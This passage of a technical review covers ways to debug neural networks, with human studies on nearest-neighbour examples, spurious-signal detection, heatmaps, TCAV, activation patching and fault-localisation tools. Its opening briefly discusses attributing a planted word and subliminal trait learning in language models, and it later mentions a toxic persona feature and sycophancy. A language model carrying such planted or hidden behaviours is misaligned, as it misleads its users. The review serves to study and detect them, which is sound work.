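The signal was steadier for single words. The gradient from the planted word alone pointed in a similar direction to the target gradient in all three runs, provided the target came from places where the word occurred in real answers. In a whole answer, the other words can easily obscure the few that carry the behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that pick up traits from apparently unrelated data. Attribution worked inconsistently there, but removing selected tokens (words or pieces of words) worked much better than removing whole examples. However, a planted word is an easy case, and Nautiyal leaves open whether the approach would work for a behaviour like sycophancy, which is spread across a whole answer.

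## Whether people find faults with the help of examples

Whichever method selects the examples, a person has to look at them and work out what went wrong. Researchers have tested people on three tasks. The most common is noticing an error, in which people see an input, the network's answer and some examples, and judge whether the answer is right. Another is prediction, in which people see an input and predict the network's answer. The third, naming the fault, matters most for diagnosis because people have to say what in the data or the model causes the failures.

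An engineer with labelled test data can find errors by comparing the outputs with the labels. Noticing errors matters more when a network is in use and its inputs are unlabelled. Diagnosis also depends on noticing errors, since nobody looks for the cause of a wrong answer they have accepted as right.

### Examples that make errors seem less wrong

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked people to rate a network's answers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 1 (strongly disagreeing that the answer was correct) to 5 (strongly agreeing). Some people saw each digit beside its three nearest training images, while others saw three unrelated digits in the same layout. The network was right about 99 percent of the time, so the researchers collected real mistakes from several training runs and varied how many each person saw.

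| Experiment | People | Share of answers that were wrong | Average rating of wrong answers, with neighbours | Average rating of wrong answers, with unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 3, 30 or 60% | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 184 | 4, 12, 20 or 28% | 1.40 | 1.24 |

In both experiments, the neighbours made wrong answers seem slightly more correct, by roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. People still clearly recognised these answers as wrong, and their ratings of right answers hardly changed. An earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, in which six of 30 answers were wrong, had produced the same pattern.

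Ford and colleagues suggest that the neighbours show the network working consistently from badly labelled data, as with the "6" classified as "0". This reaction could be useful to an engineer, because the labels may be at fault. A single rating of correctness doesn't show whether someone understands the error better or is less sure that it is an error.

The neighbours did not change how much people trusted the network as a whole, but the number of errors did. In the first experiment, people who saw the network get 30 or 60 percent of its answers wrong trusted it less than those who saw it get 3 percent wrong.

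### When people do not know the subject

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits without help, but many engineers work on images that are harder for them to judge, such as X-rays. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared familiar digits with digits from Kannada, an Indian script that their 96 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Each person judged 21 digits from each script, nine of them misclassified, and always saw three neighbours.

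Participants identified 77 percent of the errors on familiar digits but only 43 percent on Kannada digits. For right answers, the figures were almost 100 and 90 percent. The neighbours did not make up for a lack of knowledge, but the experiment does not show whether they helped, because there was no group without them.

People's opinions did not reliably show whether the examples helped. They rated the Kannada neighbours as more helpful beside right answers (4.37 out of 5) than beside wrong ones (3.71), although they had far more trouble with the wrong ones. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an example helpful when the task is easy.

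A different choice of neighbours made errors on Kannada digits easier to notice. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes an experiment in which 98 people judged 36 digits, half of them misclassified. One group saw ordinary neighbours from the class the network had predicted. The other saw typical images of that class, which the software chose by comparing training images with the class's median image in the regions most important to the network. These images were closer to the median image than ordinary neighbours were, but farther from the digit being judged.

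The typical images lowered the average rating of wrong answers from 2.83 to 2.49, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of right answers stayed almost the same (4.35 and 4.33), so people had not become more suspicious of all answers. But 2.49 is still close to the middle of the scale, and again there was no group without examples.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Showing neighbours only from the predicted class gives the viewer one-sided evidence. If a network mistakes one species of tern for another, the viewer sees five pictures of the wrong species, chosen because they resemble the bird being classified. The viewer sees no pictures of the correct species, which would look even more similar.

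Two large sets of results come from overlapping teams led by Giang Nguyen. In 2021, he, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen tested several kinds of explanation for the same image classifier, with about 30 people per method. Neighbours helped people judge the classifier's answers more than heatmaps or no explanation did.

Later results were less favourable to neighbours. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) analysed the work of 709 people recruited online, about 60 for each method and image collection. Each person saw 30 pictures with the classifier's answer and its confidence, then accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong classifier answers. To take part, people had to judge every practice picture correctly.

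On ImageNet, which mostly shows familiar things, people who saw no examples judged 81.6 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 75.8 percent for people who saw neighbours. On pictures of 200 bird species, accuracy was 65.5 percent without examples and 64.8 percent with neighbours. Although accuracy on birds was similar, people who saw neighbours accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. They rejected 33.2 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 41.2 percent for people who saw no examples.

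Nguyen and colleagues also tested a classifier that compares patches of images. It takes the 50 nearest training images, re-ranks them by how well five patches match, and chooses the most common class among the top 20. Users saw five training images with boxes around the matching patches. With the better of two versions, they rejected 53.5 percent of the wrong answers about birds and had an overall accuracy of 69.7 percent. Without the boxes, accuracy with the same kind of explanation was 65.7 percent, so the boxes seem to account for most of the gain. On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference.

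The comparison with no examples is less reliable, because each classifier had its own set of pictures and its own mistakes. The neighbour classifier may have made errors that were harder to spot. Its confidence score was also different, as it counted how many of the 20 nearest images belonged to the predicted class. The 2021 experiment used one classifier throughout, which may partly explain why neighbours did better there.

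A more direct remedy is to show images from the competing classes. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 people the nearest training image from each of the five classes that a bird classifier ranked most likely. They showed another 33 people five images from the top class alone, using the same classifier. All 60 participants came from the researchers' own institution.

The table compares the two bird studies. The last column shows how much more often people rejected wrong answers than right ones, which is a better sign that they could tell them apart than the rejection rate alone. (The figure of 3.7 percent follows from the reported averages.)

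| Study and examples shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no examples | 41.2% | 10.1% | 31.1 points |
| 2022, neighbours from the predicted class | 33.2% | 3.7% | 29.5 points |
| 2022, neighbours with matching patches marked | 53.5% | 14.0% | 39.4 points |
| *PCNN*, neighbours from the predicted class | 22.3% | 9.0% | 13.3 points |
| *PCNN*, one neighbour from each of five classes | 49.3% | 20.2% | 29.1 points |

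In the 2022 study, ordinary neighbours mainly made people more willing to accept an answer. Showing several classes in *PCNN* made them more suspicious and also improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even so, they accepted about half of the wrong answers. (*PCNN* cites the 2022 study as evidence that users accepted wrong answers 81.5 percent of the time, but that figure is the share of *all* answers they accepted. For wrong answers it was 66.8 percent.)

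Whether five classes would help in practice depends on the purpose. The classifier in *PCNN* is right on 88.6 percent of ordinary test pictures, while roughly half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. If people behaved the same way with an ordinary mixture of 1,000 pictures, the results would be approximately as follows:

| | Examples from one class | Examples from five classes |
|---|---|---|
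| Wrong answers rejected, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 832 | 763 |

Accepting every answer would be correct 886 times, so neither display would improve the final decisions. But an engineer looking for failures to investigate would find more than twice as many errors with five classes, and about a quarter of the rejected answers would be wrong in either case, so the extra checking may be worthwhile. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably reject fewer answers if they knew that most were right.

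### Predicting when a network will fail

People who understand a network's weakness should be able to predict which inputs it will get wrong. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this with 149 people and a classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and not baseball. Each person saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what it was.

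Both groups saw single pictures in the first block. In the next two blocks, one group also saw the four pictures nearest to each one. The software found these by reducing each picture's vector of 4,096 numbers to two numbers and measuring distances between the resulting points. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14.

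| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures throughout | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions, with a large effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations by the last block. But an average of 14.3 is barely better than assuming the classifier never fails. People who saw no neighbours never reached 14, so most of the gain may have come from fewer false predictions of failure.

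The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answer when most of the four belonged to the class it chose. When few did, people predicted worse than the group without neighbours. Relying on neighbours is therefore risky for an engineer, because they are a guide to the answer only if they reflect what the classifier relies on. A flat map can also place pictures close together when they are far apart in the original feature space.

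Unexpectedly, people's own labels became less accurate when they saw the neighbours. Their accuracy fell from 98.9 percent before the neighbours appeared to 92.4 percent in the second block and 93.4 percent in the third, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98 percent. On one picture, only 56 percent of the people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99 percent of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary pictures.

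When an engineer uses neighbours to look for wrong labels, the neighbours can influence the engineer's judgement of whether a label is wrong. A sensible check would be to have someone label the suspicious images without seeing the neighbours or the network's answer, then compare the results.

Some participants also formed ideas about what the classifier relied on. One who did well concluded that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves. Another, who did badly, wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Ideas like the first participant's come close to naming a fault, but the experiment did not test whether any of them were right.

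### Recognising a network with a planted fault

The test most relevant to diagnosis used networks trained with known spurious signals. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people would detect such a signal without knowing what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and added either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

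To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they measured how often adding it changed the answer. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, the spurious score is

$$\text{score}(c, j) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network chooses for an input $x$ without the signal, and $x + c$ is the same input with the signal added. Suppose the network places 100 X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding a tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

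Before involving any users, the researchers tested three kinds of explanation by calculation. Influence rankings could reveal the signal if the test image contained it. For a tagged hand, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the network was faulty than when it was sound. For images without the signal, the researchers measured the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, which did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound networks. An engineer who inspected only untagged hands might therefore see nothing unusual.

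Even with a tagged hand, the list of top-ranked images could be falsely reassuring. More of those images came from the correct class for the faulty networks than for the sound one. This makes sense if the tag appears only in that class, because a faulty network then treats the tagged images as very similar. A viewer who checked only whether the examples came from the right class would have judged the faulty networks to be better than the sound one.

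The other two kinds of explanation also had weaknesses. Heatmaps often marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it somewhat when the network did not. TCAV, a concept method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a property the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. Both methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

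They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants said how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told of signals | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told of signals | Faulty model, told |
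|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influence rankings, the faulty model received a median rating of 3 in both groups, compared with 4 when people saw no explanation. People who had not been told of signals also gave the sound model a 3 with influence rankings and a 4 without, so the rankings made them more cautious about both models but did not help them tell the two apart.

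Heatmaps and concept scores did a little better by this measure, since their uninformed groups gave the sound model a higher median than the faulty one. But a 3 means undecided, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty model. The only median below 3 came from people who used concept scores and had been told of possible signals.

The median ratings are only rough evidence. People who knew about possible signals but saw no explanation gave the *faulty* model the higher median rating, 4 compared with 3. This suggests that a one-point difference can arise for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The influence rankings were also indirect, because the researchers made the calculation practical by training a simpler model to imitate each network and computing influence on the imitation. The imitation's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's,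 so some examples may have mattered more to the imitation than to the network.

We also can't tell from a person's recommendation whether they found the fault. Someone could reject the faulty model for a mistaken reason, or notice the signal and still consider the model good enough to use. The participants explained their decisions, but the published results give only the ratings, not how many people named the right signal.

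### Experts who can test their suspicions

Most participants were not engineers, but that is only a partial reason to discount these results. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, about half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and 51 of the 200 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. The paper does not give separate results for them. The results with Kannada digits also suggest that knowledge of the subject may matter more than experience with machine learning. A radiologist, for example, might see at once that a hospital tag has no medical meaning, which a programmer might miss.

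The participants judged prepared explanations, which is a stronger reason for caution. An engineer can instead choose which inputs to examine, retrieve more examples, compare them with a random sample and edit the suspected signal out of an image. The choice of input was critical in the Adebayo experiment because influence rankings could reveal the tag only for tagged images. An engineer who starts from a failure may already have such an image. If a tag made the network classify an adult's hand as pre-pubertal, the tag is on that X-ray, and the influential training images should have tags too.

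Someone checking a network before release has no such starting point. If every tagged image in the test set also belongs to the pre-puberty class, the tag leads only to right answers, which nobody has a reason to investigate. The poor results with uninformed people therefore apply more directly to this kind of audit than to investigating a known failure.

Engineers can also use the spurious score outside the experiment. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto a hundred X-rays from other classes and count how many of the network's answers change, which takes little time and no retraining. This measures an effect that a few examples can only suggest. It does not help with a signal that nobody suspects, such as a slight background blur, and experience may not help much there either.

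Smaller studies are consistent with the idea that people do better when they have something specific to look for. Participants who removed prototypes with Proto-RSet knew to look for coloured squares, and practitioners who used Barlow already had groups of failures to examine. None of the experiments described here covered a whole diagnosis by experts, from retrieving examples for an unexplained failure to retraining the network and measuring the result.

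### What practitioners use

A method can also fail to help because engineers don't use it. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people with at least three years' experience in jobs such as data scientist or machine learning software engineer. The researchers gave each person a hypothetical image model and asked them to decide whether to release it or correct its failures first.

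The interviewees worked in very different ways, often needed help from colleagues, and had no standard for deciding that a model was ready. They found and corrected some faults but overlooked others. Most did not know the research on debugging machine learning, and they generally did not use tools from it, even where these might have helped. Balayn and colleagues had expected explanation methods to be among the research tools most used in practice, because so many papers present debugging as one of the purposes of these methods.

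Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and people have less reason to investigate a hypothetical model than a real failure at work. The interviews also predate the current generation of AI models, so the tools in use may have changed. But lack of familiarity is a practical obstacle, because an engineer who has never used influence rankings may not know that whether the fault appears can depend on the choice of test image. Balayn and colleagues recommend specialised training, a library of good practices and tools that cover more kinds of fault, including faults in the content of datasets.

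## Comparison with other ways of debugging neural networks

Stored examples are most useful when the fault is in the training data. They reveal much less about a learning rate that is too high or a layer of the wrong size, because these faults affect what the network learns from every example. Other debugging methods examine the failed input, the pattern of errors, the network's internal calculations or the program that trained it.

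### Heatmaps

The simplest kind of heatmap uses the gradient. If $F_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, the value at pixel $i$ is

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient of the network's score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and needs no training data.

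The gradient can miss a property that matters. Suppose the "wolf" score rises in step with the amount of snow until it reaches 1, then stays level. In a picture with a snow value of 2, the gradient for snow is zero, although the score would drop to zero without snow. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope on the way from a baseline input $\bar x$ to the real one:

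$$(x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of no snow, the average slope is 0.5, so snow gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is its full contribution. But the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an all-black image, black pixels always get a score of zero, even when the network relied on an animal's black nose.

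In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults and checked whether heatmaps revealed them.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10 percent of the training labels | Almost the same pattern for a picture with a wrong label as with the right one |
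| Lost weights | Reset the layers of a trained VGG-16 network, from the top down | Hardly any change with several methods |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks that had learned digits, animals or ImageNet | Often a similar pattern to that from a network trained on clothing |

The result for the background is encouraging, but it depends on the reference used. On a scale where 1 means that two images have the same structure, the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference heatmap. High agreement was likely because the researchers had built this reference partly from a heatmap of the background alone. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

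Heatmaps failed to reveal wrong labels because they mark the pixels that affect the answer, and these may be the bird's pixels whether the network has learned to call that picture a bird or a dog. Heatmaps were also misleading when a digit network was given unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Its plain-gradient heatmaps looked similar to those from a clothing network (a visual similarity of 0.70), but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.001). An engineer with only the digit network would have no second heatmap for comparison and could easily accept the first as normal.

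Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for sale) to 5 (definitely ready). The median ratings with three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. The model trained on wrong labels got the lowest ratings, 1, 2 and 1, mainly because people could see that its answers were wrong.

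Later work set conditions for using heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues found in a 200-person study that uninformed people did not clearly reject a faulty model. They advise computing the heatmap for an input that contains the suspected signal and for the class that the signal predicts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect spurious signals that nobody suspects, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of method on this task.

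When people miss a fault, the explanation may lack the necessary information, or people may have overlooked that information. To separate these possibilities, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a program on the same material a participant would see. One task is to recognise whether a model's training data had a planted defect, such as missing values replaced with the average. If the program cannot do this, people probably can't either. The program's success is weaker evidence that people can, because a program can pick up patterns that a person would never notice.

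### Concept tests

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, the concept method from the 200-person study, in 2018. An engineer who suspects snow would use it as follows:

1. Collect pictures of snow and a set of random pictures.
2. Record the feature vectors of both sets at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the snow pictures, represents snow.
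4. For each wolf picture, calculate whether the "wolf" score rises when its feature vector $z$ moves slightly in that direction.
5. Report the fraction of wolf pictures for which it does:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{wolf}} : \nabla_z F_{\text{wolf}}(x) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_{\text{wolf}}|}$$

If the score rises for 90 of 100 wolf pictures, the result is 0.9. The engineer then repeats the test with other random pictures in place of the snow pictures. Results near 0.5 would suggest that the effect of snow is real, but results near 0.9 would mean that almost any direction gives the same result.

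The fraction ignores the size of the effect, so 90 tiny increases count as much as 90 large ones. The direction $v$ may also represent something other than snow. If the snow pictures are brighter than the random ones, $v$ will partly represent brightness.

The greater limitation is that the engineer has to suspect a concept, such as hospital tags, before collecting pictures to test it. Stored examples can suggest a concept to test, for instance when ten neighbours all have tags.

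### Error analysis by subgroup

Another approach needs no access to the network's internals. The engineer sorts labelled test examples by some property and compares the error rates. In this invented case, the classifier is right on 94.5 percent of 800 test pictures:

| | With snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 18 of 20 wrong (90%) | 12 of 380 wrong (3%) |
| Wolves | 4 of 380 wrong (1%) | 10 of 20 wrong (50%) |

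The table shows a very high error rate in the two small groups, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy. It also shows how much of the problem a repair would have to address, which a handful of neighbours cannot show.

Small groups need care. If a group has $n$ examples and an error rate of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 20 pictures and an error rate of 30 percent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. An engineer who tests 100 groups at the usual 5 percent level should also expect about five false alarms.

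The pattern in the table suggests that snow is involved in the errors but does not explain how the fault arose. The training set may have lacked huskies on snow, many of those huskies may have had the wrong label, or something that accompanies snow, such as thicker winter fur, may have caused the errors. Subgroup analysis also works only for properties that somebody has recorded. Barlow, HUDD and SAFE partly avoid this by forming groups from feature vectors, but a person still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

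### Interventions on internal activations

Setting a unit to zero is a crude test of whether it contributed to a failure, because the unit may rarely be zero. Activation patching uses a more realistic value from a second input. The engineer runs the network on the husky in snow and on a copy edited to show grass instead, then copies selected activations from the grass run into the snow run and recomputes the later layers.

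Let $m$ be the "husky" score minus the "wolf" score. The share of the difference that the copied activations account for is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{snow}}}{m_{\text{grass}} - m_{\text{snow}}}$$

If $m$ is −2 with snow, 3 with grass and 1 after the engineer copies one suspected feature, the share is 3/5, or 60 percent. The answer also changes from "wolf" to "husky", so the feature contributed to this failure. Copying a whole layer would be uninformative in an ordinary network. The share would always be 100 percent, because everything after that layer depends only on its activations.

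A feature with a small effect may still contribute to the error, because other features may carry the same information. The reverse test, copying the feature from the snow run into the grass run, can help. If the answer changes to "wolf", that feature is enough to cause the error in this picture.

Patching can show what inside the network caused a behaviour, but not where that cause came from. In the original husky experiment, a snow feature could have come from Inception's earlier training, while its connection with wolves came from the new pictures. Similarly, steering showed that the toxic persona feature affected GPT-4o's behaviour, but finding the kind of text behind such features took separate experiments.

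### Tools that examine the training run or the program

A network can fail even on sound training data because the training program sets the wrong learning rate, loss function or layer size. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), by the group that built the tools DeepLocalize and DeepDiagnosis, notes that one symptom can have many causes. If the loss stops falling, the learning rate may be wrong, a layer may have stopped passing on its signal, the data may have the wrong scale or the loss function may not suit the task. Nearest neighbours would do little to distinguish these causes, since all of them can produce poor features and give an input neighbours from mixed classes.

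*An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools on 33 faulty programs. Seventeen had planted faults, and 16 had real faults that developers had reported. Together they covered 12 types of fault.

| Tool | What it examines | How it finds a fault | Fault types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 20 training runs | Classifiers that have learned from programs with planted faults | 5 |
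| DeepDiagnosis | One training run | Rules that link symptoms, such as vanishing gradients, to likely causes | 7 |
| Neuralint | The program, without training | 23 rules about the structure of the network and the use of software libraries | 6 |
| UMLAUT | One training run and the program | Ten rules of thumb | 4 |

DeepFD did best, but it found only 33 percent of a program's known faults on average. Neuralint and UMLAUT each found 19 percent, and on average, fewer than a quarter of each tool's suggestions were right. DeepFD's lead depends on generous scoring. It can report that an activation function is wrong but not which layer contains it, and its average drops to 20 percent without the five programs where this mattered.

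Different changes can repair the same program, so Humbatova and colleagues searched for alternatives that worked at least as well as the known repair, and found some for 22 of the 33 programs. With these included, DeepFD's average rose to 55 percent and Neuralint's to 36 percent. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers counted each tool's best match with any acceptable repair. Programs with planted faults averaged 53 alternatives, so a tool had many chances to match one by luck.

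The tools' average running times on these small programs ranged from 7 to 278 seconds. Neuralint was the fastest because it does no training, but DeepFD's 20 training runs would take too much computation for a large language model. Some of the advice was useless. UMLAUT recommended using a softmax function in the last layer of 31 programs, although 61 percent of them already had one.

DEFault combines both sources of information. Jahan, Shah and colleagues trained it on about 14,650 altered programs (*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). One classifier uses measurements from the training run to predict whether a program is faulty, and seven others predict which categories of fault it has. For a layer fault, DEFault then ranks properties of the program, such as the number of neurons, by how much they contributed to that prediction.

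On 52 real programs, DEFault recognised 94 percent as faulty and named at least one correct category for 63 percent. The paper describes all 52 as faulty, so the first figure gives little information about false alarms. DEFault ranked the root cause first for four of the seven layer faults (57.1 percent) and among the top five for six (85.7 percent), but seven cases are too few for these percentages to be precise.

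### Programs the tools have not seen

A tool that learns from training runs may learn to recognise the programs instead of their faults. Researchers usually make many faulty versions of each program, and a random split puts versions of the same program in both the training and the test data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) measured the effect with 38 programs and four types of fault. A simple classifier that saw the first five epochs (passes through the training data) had a balanced accuracy of 0.469 with a random split. When none of the test programs appeared in the training data, it scored 0.279, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. With DEFault's features and a random forest, the kind of classifier DEFault uses, balanced accuracy fell by 0.34.

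*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) is a larger dataset, with 14,227 training runs made from 59 programs that developers had posted on Stack Overflow. Jahan introduced faults by making 27 kinds of change to the source code. For every epoch, the dataset records 30 values, including the loss, the accuracy, and statistics about weights, gradients and activations.

Jahan tested classifiers on unseen programs. They had difficulty deciding whether a run was faulty, with a balanced accuracy of 0.568, when always answering "faulty" would score 0.5. They were better at naming the category of a known fault, scoring 0.465 against about 0.14 for guessing among seven categories. The classifier saw the whole run, which may partly explain why it did better than the one limited to five epochs. Using only the last epoch lowered the score to 0.422.

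The classifier scored 0.70 for faults in the weights, 0.52 for wrong loss functions and zero for wrong activation functions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Wrong loss functions may be easier to identify than wrong activation functions because a different loss formula often gives numbers on a different scale. The classifiers were untuned, so better tools may be possible.

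DEFault and Deep4ge both leave out faults in the training data, and neither covers Transformers, the design behind current language models. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) addresses Transformers. Language models may become the better tool for finding program faults. Gunel Jahangirova reported in *Session 1 Opening Keynote* (2026), at the software testing conference AST 2026, that they performed strongly compared with existing tools. The models may have had an advantage if the test faults came from public posts in their training data.

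Few realistic test cases exist for any of these tools. Humbatova and colleagues describe a review of 490 faults from five collections, only 18 of which were both realistic and reproducible.

### Four faults and what each method would reveal

Suppose a network that distinguishes birds from dogs fails for one of four reasons: flipped training labels, a spurious background, an input unlike anything in the training data, or a wrong loss function. The table combines the experimental results with expectations based on how each method works.

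| Method | Flipped labels | Spurious background | Unfamiliar input | Wrong loss function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Neighbours with wrong labels | Neighbours with the same background | Unusually distant neighbours | Perhaps neighbours from mixed classes |
| Influence estimates | Mislabelled pictures near the top | Pictures with the same background, if the failed input has it | A list with no clear warning | Little |
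| Learned prototypes | Perhaps a prototype from a mislabelled picture | A prototype that shows the background | Weak matches with all prototypes | Perhaps poor prototypes |
| Top-activating examples | Little | A feature that responds to the background | Perhaps features unusual for the class | Little |
| Heatmaps | A normal-looking pattern | Emphasis on the background | Often a normal-looking pattern | Little |
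| TCAV | Little | Sensitivity to the background, if someone tests for it | Little | Little |
| Subgroup errors | More errors in a group with many wrong labels | More errors on unusual backgrounds | More errors in that group, if it has labels | Perhaps errors in most groups |
| Activation interventions | Features that produce the wrong answer | A background feature that changes the answer | Features that produce the wrong answer | Little |
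| DeepFD and DeepDiagnosis | Perhaps unstable training | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly the loss function |
| Neuralint | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A loss that does not fit the last layer |

The first trials of influence functions by Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the first two columns. To find mislabelled examples, an engineer would have had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set, or roughly 950 of 8,600 pictures. For inputs with a spurious background, 91 percent of the 86 most influential pictures also had one. The 91 percent is hard to judge without knowing what share of the whole training set had such a background, because if half did, chance alone would give 50 percent.

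A spurious background is the easiest of the four faults to find through stored examples, at least when it is visible. Checking the program or the loss may not reveal it, because the program can be correct and the loss can fall smoothly. A wrong loss function is the hardest to find through examples, because every neighbour can have a correct label and a sensible background while the program trains the network towards the wrong goal.

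Access and cost often decide which method an engineer can use. The costs below are rough estimates for an ordinary image network.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Feature vectors and training data | One pass through the data, then a quick search | Weak, because similarity is not influence |
| Influence estimates | Weights, gradients and training data | A gradient for each training example | Moderate, but retraining may disagree |
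| Learned prototypes | A network of this special design | Training the network, then very little | Strong about which match raised the score, weak about what the match represents |
| Top-activating examples | Activations and a varied set of inputs | One pass through the inputs | Weak without an intervention |
| Heatmaps | Usually gradients, and the failed input | Seconds | Weak to moderate about the input, none about the data |
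| TCAV | Activations, gradients and examples of the concept | Minutes, plus collecting the examples | Moderate for the tested concept only |
| Subgroup errors | Outputs, correct labels and recorded properties | Mainly the work of labelling | Strong about where failures occur, weak about why |
| Activation interventions | The ability to change activations | A few runs of the network for each test | Strong about causes inside the network, none about the data |
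| DeepFD and DeepDiagnosis | The training program and data | From one to 20 training runs | Weak until a suggested repair works |
| Neuralint | The source code | Seconds | Weak until a suggested repair works |
| Retraining test | The training program and data | At least two full training runs | Strongest, if it includes a fair comparison run |

### An order for using the methods

The order below is a judgement, since none of the experiments described here compared whole sequences of methods. It starts with easy checks and with checks for faults that would make later evidence misleading.

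1. Check that the output is really wrong and that the software prepared the input as it did in training. A wrong test label or a badly scaled image would waste all the later work.
2. Review the training program and the record of the training run. Neighbours and influence scores mean little if a wrong loss function or learning rate has spoiled the network's features. An automatic tool can suggest what to look at, but its error rate is too high for an engineer to accept its answer without testing it.
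3. Compare error rates between subgroups. This shows whether the failure is common enough to justify a repair and supplies more failures of the same kind.
4. Retrieve the nearest neighbours of several failures, together with their labels and distances. One search can reveal wrong labels, a shared background or a gap in the data.
5. Edit the suspected property in the failed input, using a heatmap to choose the region if necessary. The edit comes before influence estimates because it costs almost nothing and directly tests the effect on the output.
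6. Estimate influence if the engineer needs to know which training examples to change.
7. Use TCAV or activation patching if the edit leaves the cause unclear. TCAV suits a concept with plenty of example pictures, and patching suits a failure with a closely matched input that the network gets right.
8. Change the suspected data or program, train again and compare the result with a control run. This comes last because it usually costs the most, but it is the only step that tests the repair itself.

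A different order is better for some symptoms. If a network has performed badly on everything since the start of training, the engineer should review the program thoroughly before studying individual pictures. When a network worked until it moved to a new hospital, its inputs are probably unfamiliar, so it is better to start with distances and subgroup errors.

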